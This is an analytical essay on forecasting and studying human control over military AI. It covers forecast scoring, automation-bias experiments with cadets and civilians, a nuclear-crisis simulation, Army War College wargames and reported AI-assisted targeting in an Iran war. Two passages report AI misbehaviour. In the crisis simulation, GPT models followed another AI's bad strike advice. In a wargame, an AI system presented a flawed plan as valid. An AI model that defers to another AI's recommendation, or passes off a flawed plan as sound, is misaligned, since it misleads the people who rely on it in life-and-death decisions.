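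Kwong and colleagues warn that quoting a probability of nuclear use to two or three significant figures suggests far more knowledge than anyone has. The same warning applies equally to forecasts about autonomous weapons. On Metaculus, 17 people collectively gave a 7.4 per cent chance that no G-20 country would field fully autonomous weapons before 2050. It would have been fairer to report this as "somewhere below 20 per cent", perhaps with the range of individual answers.

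Their participants also had trouble with conditional probabilities, some even after an explanation and practice. Officers and lawyers are likely to have the same trouble. In the survey of American national security practitioners, nearly one in six respondents gave dates for human-level AI in an impossible order. Kwong and colleagues asked for estimates covering the duration of a crisis, and nuclear specialists imagined a faster crisis than the forecasters did. Most forecasters said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates. In a study of human roles, asking about a fixed date would avoid this ambiguity, but asking what would happen "during a war" would reintroduce it.

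Kwong and colleagues argue that the spread of estimates reflects real disagreement about escalation, which policymakers ought to know about, and they don't conclude that people should stop forecasting. Most participants said that a crisis was hard to predict, yet their numbers implied, on average, 70 to 75 per cent confidence in one particular route to all-out nuclear war, and participants disagreed about which route. Exposing such contradictions could be equally useful in studies of human roles. For example, an officer might say that nobody can know what will happen by 2045, but give probabilities that make jamming almost the only way human approval could end.

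The defence is weaker where people disagree only because they read the question differently, so organisers should clarify the wording first and then see how much disagreement remains.

### How many outcomes a test would need

Even with perfect wording, researchers would need many outcomes to find out whether long-range forecasts of human roles are any good. Suppose a panel gives 10 per cent to each of a set of events, and the true rate is 20 per cent. The panel is understating the danger by half. The number of independent resolved questions needed to detect this is about:

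*n* = [1.96√(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84√(0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting a correct panel's forecasts to 5 per cent, in a test that looks for errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error if the true rate is 20 per cent. With 86 questions, about nine events should occur if the panel is right, and 15 or more would be enough to reject its forecasts.

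| Panel says | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 316 |
| 10% | 20% | 86 |
| 10% | 30% | 24 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest sample. With ten questions, the chance that none of the events would happen is 35 per cent if the true rate is 10 per cent, and 11 per cent if it is 20 per cent. If none happened, that would be only modest evidence that the panel was right.

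Only a handful of forecasting questions about military autonomy have resolved so far, and most of those were about what organisations would say. Asking the same question about many armies, as Tetlock and colleagues did with countries, would help. But if forecasters answered one new ten-year question about each of 20 armies every decade, collecting 86 outcomes would still take more than 40 years.

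The outcomes also wouldn't be independent, because the same wars and technologies affect all the armies. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.1, 86 questions carry about as much information as nine independent ones (86/(1 + 0.1 × 85) ≈ 9). Adding more armies could never raise this equivalent number above ten. Researchers can pool questions with different stated probabilities, which makes it easier to find enough of them, but the outcomes would still be correlated.

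### Early indicators and conditional questions

One remedy is to ask about early indicators, events that should happen sooner if a long-range forecast is right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that an army will drop human approval for attacks by 2045. The forecaster also thinks the chance of a public test of attacks without human approval by 2030 is 60 per cent if the army will drop approval by 2045, and 20 per cent if it won't. If the test takes place, the estimate should rise to (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 56 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 18 per cent.

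This lets people learn something by 2030 instead of waiting until 2045. But the 60 and 20 per cent are themselves judgements, and nobody can check them without comparing many armies, including some that dropped approval and some that did not. An army might also hold a public test as a bluff, or to study the risks before banning such attacks.

The existential risk tournament gives little support for using indicators to identify good forecasters and then trusting their long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on the risks by 2100. The test was limited to three years and 38 questions, so short-term skill may still be useful over decades. Further questions resolve in 2030 and should allow a better test.

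Most forecasters' records are also short. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Good Judgment Open and similar platforms rarely ask questions that last more than two years. Some scoring rules reward dishonest answers to the kinds of questions that make good indicators. One weights a forecaster's Brier score by how long they took part, so if a 100-day question resolves on day ten, people who forecast during those ten days count as having taken part throughout.

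Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10 per cent chance that an army will announce a policy change in the first ten days and no chance that it will do so later. They plan to forecast only during those ten days. Their forecast gets full weight if the announcement comes and a tenth of the weight if it doesn't. Their best strategy is to state 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. Organisers can prevent this by giving the forecast the same weight whether or not the announcement comes.

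Conditional questions ask for a separate forecast for each possible law or war, so a change in politics doesn't make all the forecasts obsolete. But comparing forecasts with and without a law doesn't isolate the law's effect, since the events that lead Congress to pass it may also affect the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) therefore suggests asking people to assume that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else the same, and to compare this forecast with one without the policy.

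A forecaster studying human roles could be asked, "If Congress required human approval of every strike from tomorrow, how likely would the Air Force be to field, by 2040, an aircraft that attacks without approval?" With this wording, the forecaster doesn't have to guess what might lead Congress to act.

However, the question will probably never resolve, because Congress won't pass the law tomorrow. Ordinary conditional questions resolve more often, but if each condition has a 20 per cent chance of being met, researchers need about 430 questions to get 86 outcomes.

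### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that nobody can settle soon, or at all. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for how closely they predict the other group's median answer. Since everyone expects the other group to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the true one.

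In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten forecasting questions about matters such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases on 30 June. They told one group that it would be scored on accuracy, another that it would be scored on how closely it matched a panel of superforecasters, and a third that it would not be scored. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both groups did better than the third. On the full range of each forecast, the group scored on accuracy did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

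This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but the questions resolved in less than four weeks. The experiment also left out the method's central feature, which is that two groups predict each other. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth. Two groups of equal skill might behave differently. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers when the answers can't be checked, and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

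Both groups could settle on an easy answer. If everyone says 50 per cent, everyone gets a perfect score, whatever armies go on to do. Karger and colleagues reply that this shouldn't happen if people know that at least one participant will forecast carefully and expect others who do so to reach the same answer. That seems reasonable for deaths from a disease, where careful researchers use similar data, but less convincing for human approval in 2045, where careful people reach very different answers.

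Secret information is a worse problem. If an officer knows of a classified plan to drop approval and the other group probably doesn't, reciprocal scoring rewards the officer for ignoring the plan and repeating what the public already believes. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. But if the fact is classified and each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that all of them miss it is 95 per cent.

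A defence ministry could avoid this by scoring a random sample of questions against its own secret records, although it could not score forecasts for 2045 until that year. Lehmann notes that honest answers remain the best strategy when people know that only some of their forecasts will be checked. The sample must be random, because scoring only the cases that leak would distort the incentives again.

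The existential risk tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while those who did it worst put it at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. People who understand their opponents' arguments may see less danger. Alternatively, people may tend to assume others agree with them, so those whose views are close to the majority's predict others' forecasts better, whether or not the majority is right. If most specialists wrongly believe that governments will insist on human approval, those who share that belief could likewise be better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts about human roles.

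Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that methods like this would be worthwhile even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That period could cover an armed force's next purchase of drones or revision of its rules, but only the start of the career of an officer who joins today.

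## How the expectations compare with experiments and current practice

Elicited judgements show what people expect or want a human role to be, experiments show how people behave in such a role, and reports from wars show what armed forces do. Researchers can therefore use experiments and reports to test some of the assumptions behind forecasts for 2040. For example, someone who expects officers to keep a veto over strikes usually assumes that those officers will use it when the software is wrong. Experiments with today's cadets and civilians only partly support that assumption.

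### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The researchers measured automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The cadets, all on a compulsory course, took part in May 2025 for a small amount of course credit, and 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

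Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice could be right or wrong, which made eight combinations, and in a ninth condition participants received no advice.

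Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer from the AI, and as algorithm aversion when a participant didn't switch to a right one. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
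| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted for differences between participants) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't switch to a right AI answer, out of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the civilians, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also paid more attention to reliability, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

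Some of the civilians' "bias" may have been sensible, though. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent accuracy is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The aversion figures are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their 516 cadet trials roughly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the 44 per cent seems to include cadets whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, that would explain about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ignoring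 good advice is more common than following bad advice. Ignoring good advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues point out that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Kahn and colleagues plausibly suggest that West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, may explain the cadets' better results. But the difference could also come from how West Point selects its students, or from timing, since the cadets answered three years later than the civilians, after many more people had used AI. In the adjusted comparison, people with more AI background didn't make significantly fewer errors, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation.

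### A doubtful warning of nuclear attack

People deferred to AI more often in a crisis simulation from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao describes in *AI-nuclear integration*. The 113 participants considered five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

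In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming. Two of the three groups saw what they believed was an AI assessment, which put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. One of these groups had found the AI reliable in all four earlier crises, and 31.4 per cent of its members struck. The other had seen the AI fail badly once, and 9.1 per cent struck. In the third group, which had no AI advice, 8.8 per cent struck.

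These percentages fit 11 people out of 35, 4 out of 44 and 3 out of 34. Tao reports that the difference is statistically significant, but it depends on about eight people, so its size is very uncertain. Four good results also justify little trust, because a system that is right only 80 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of getting four in a row right (0.8⁴).

Tao acknowledges that no group received the same warning from a person, so participants might have deferred to any confident adviser. This is a serious possibility because participants in the West Point experiment followed human and AI advice about equally often. In addition, 68 per cent of Tao's participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested whether they would follow a dubious warning.

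The most useful finding for training is that seeing the AI fail once apparently removed the excessive trust. An armed force could cheaply include such failures in its exercises. But the experiment doesn't show whether the people who had seen the AI fail would also have ignored a sound warning, which could be just as dangerous.

Tao also ran the simulation with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. When the AI adviser had a reliable record, GPT-3.5 followed its bad advice in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are long out of date, but the result is still a reason to test whether a second AI system that checks the first would judge independently.

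### Two exercises with military staffs

Staff officers work in teams and have more than 105 seconds, but that doesn't always protect them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which participants used Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI.

In one game, a team planned an operation for the US Army's Pacific command. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using the software, Donovan, which was running GPT-4o. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution, and it produced a plan that looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

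In the other exercise, student strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. But the students did not consider Taiwan, and the software did not mention it, which the lead facilitator criticised. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, produce a consideration that has no precedent in its data. A single omission by a system from mid-2025 can't establish that, especially as the students missed Taiwan too.

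Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They describe one run of each exercise and give no results for similar teams without the software. Those teams might also have kept to a bad first plan. More broadly, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* states that wargames with AI have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and procurement. The company has a commercial interest in more such exercises, but it is right about the evidence. Researchers could test this better by giving the same scenario to perhaps 40 teams, half of them with software that recommends a plan with a known flaw, and measuring how long each team takes to abandon a bad plan.

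Such a test could also vary whether participants answer before or after they see advice. The West Point cadets had to commit to an answer first, whereas the War College team asked the software first and then had to set the software's suggestion aside. An officer who reviews recommended targets, like the War College team, sees the recommendation first, so the cadets' low error rate may understate how often officers would err in targeting.

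### AI in current wars

On 20 October 2026, Robin Geiss warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. Geiss directs UNIDIR, the UN institute that ran the table-top exercises. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026), the institute's concerns include the shrinking time between identifying a target and striking it, and the unprecedented number of targets that forces can attack each day. His warning is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but the war in Iran gives it some support.

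American forces in the Iran war have used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and other data to help find targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all American strikes. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that outsiders don't know exactly how the military used it.

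Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, also quotes him as saying AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Both can be true, because software can speed up the search for targets without shortening the final review.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each, because staff may have checked many of the targets before the war and several people can review targets at once. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an American unit in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 targets and each spent 12 hours only on review, they would have about 14 minutes for each target. Central Command presumably had far more staff, but its reviewers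 also had other work. Researchers would need the number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target to establish how hurried they were, and neither figure appears to be public.

The time an operator has may not be the most important detail. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generates targeting recommendations in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the crucial human decision came before any operator looked at a recommendation. If the software's confidence figures are accurate and a commander lowers the required confidence from 90 to 80 per cent, 20 in 100 of the targets that only just qualify will be wrong instead of 10, and operators will have to catch the extra errors.

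Weapons that attack without human approval still seem to be rare. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes humans as still in control, though "very remotely", in the drone wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but that armed forces haven't widely used them this way.

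### Formal and effective approval

A person has a formal role when the rules require their approval, but an effective one only if they can reject a bad recommendation. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are mistakes, and each strike requires a reviewer's approval. The reviewers' formal role is the same whether they catch 45 of the mistakes and let five bad strikes go ahead, or catch only five and let 45 go ahead.

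An American air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a human role was effective. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when the article appeared, so AI's part in the strike was still unresolved.

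Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* blames flawed intelligence more than AI, and says people had validated the strike using satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If that is right, automation bias is not the only reason a veto can fail. The reviewers may have been conscientious but still ineffective, because they relied on the same outdated information as the software. Another hour would have helped only if they had used it to get newer information.

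Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts already regard human oversight as a rubber stamp, and former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with the software. The share of recommendations that officers reject would be better evidence than these impressions, but a rejection rate of 1 per cent could mean either that the software is excellent or that the officers are careless. An armed force could find out which by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

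Field results are also hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead increased. This undermines the claim that AI made the strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the intensity of the fighting or the choice of targets may also have changed.

### The November 2026 meeting in Geneva

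Governments have not agreed on what role people must keep. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

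On 21 November, the parties agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

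The compromise is consistent with the Metaculus crowd's forecast that the United States is unlikely to sign a treaty banning these weapons before 2031, though it doesn't settle the question. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, who had taken part in SIPRI's workshop, gave NPR the kind of ethical reason that the workshop report often lacked. She objects to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions at all, and says that better technology can't fix this.

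### Where expectations and evidence meet

Experts' worries about speed have proved well founded. The Hamburg survey recorded them more than four years before the Iran war. The American practitioners deserve less credit for foresight because they answered during the war.

The experiments also support the experts' worry about overreliance, but they suggest that overreliance varies greatly with training and experience. A forecast that "officers will trust AI too much" is therefore too general. It would be more useful to ask how often officers with particular training will approve a wrong recommendation.

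The evidence conflicts most with the expectation that a human veto will keep people in control. Participants in the UNIDIR and Estonian studies generally wanted people to keep control of the final decision to attack. If Cooper's description is accurate, American practice in Iran formally meets that wish. But if the commentary on Minab is right, the decisive mistake arose before the attack, and the final review didn't catch it. Strict final approval can't make up for weak earlier checks if the reviewer has no independent information.

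None of this would necessarily affect the forecasts that look most relevant. The Metaculus question about fully autonomous weapons in G-20 countries depends on whether there is a human in the loop. An army whose officers approved every recommendation without reading it could still count as having one.

### From cadets to commanders

Commanders in war might defer to AI either more or less than the participants in these experiments did. Tao notes that decision-makers may think harder when lives are at stake, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and complexity impair judgement, and months of good results could build far more trust in a system than four practice crises. Neither experiment can show which effects are stronger.

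The experiments also leave out the organisation around a commander. The cadets worked alone and could reject advice without justifying it to a superior, whereas a commander may have orders to increase the number of strikes, or procedures that require staff to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that if such procedures require more trust than the software's accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote them are at fault, and a test of individual judgement wouldn't detect the problem.

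Their experiment also couldn't measure what happens when a person fails to act because the software raises no alarm. For example, if the software doesn't mark a school on the map and the commander never sees it, the commander has nothing to veto. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing serving officers at different career stages, as well as teams. Such tests should use software that the officers already trust, include some dangers it doesn't mark, and let participants delay a decision to ask for more information. The results would show whether officers seek that information when a superior is waiting for an answer.
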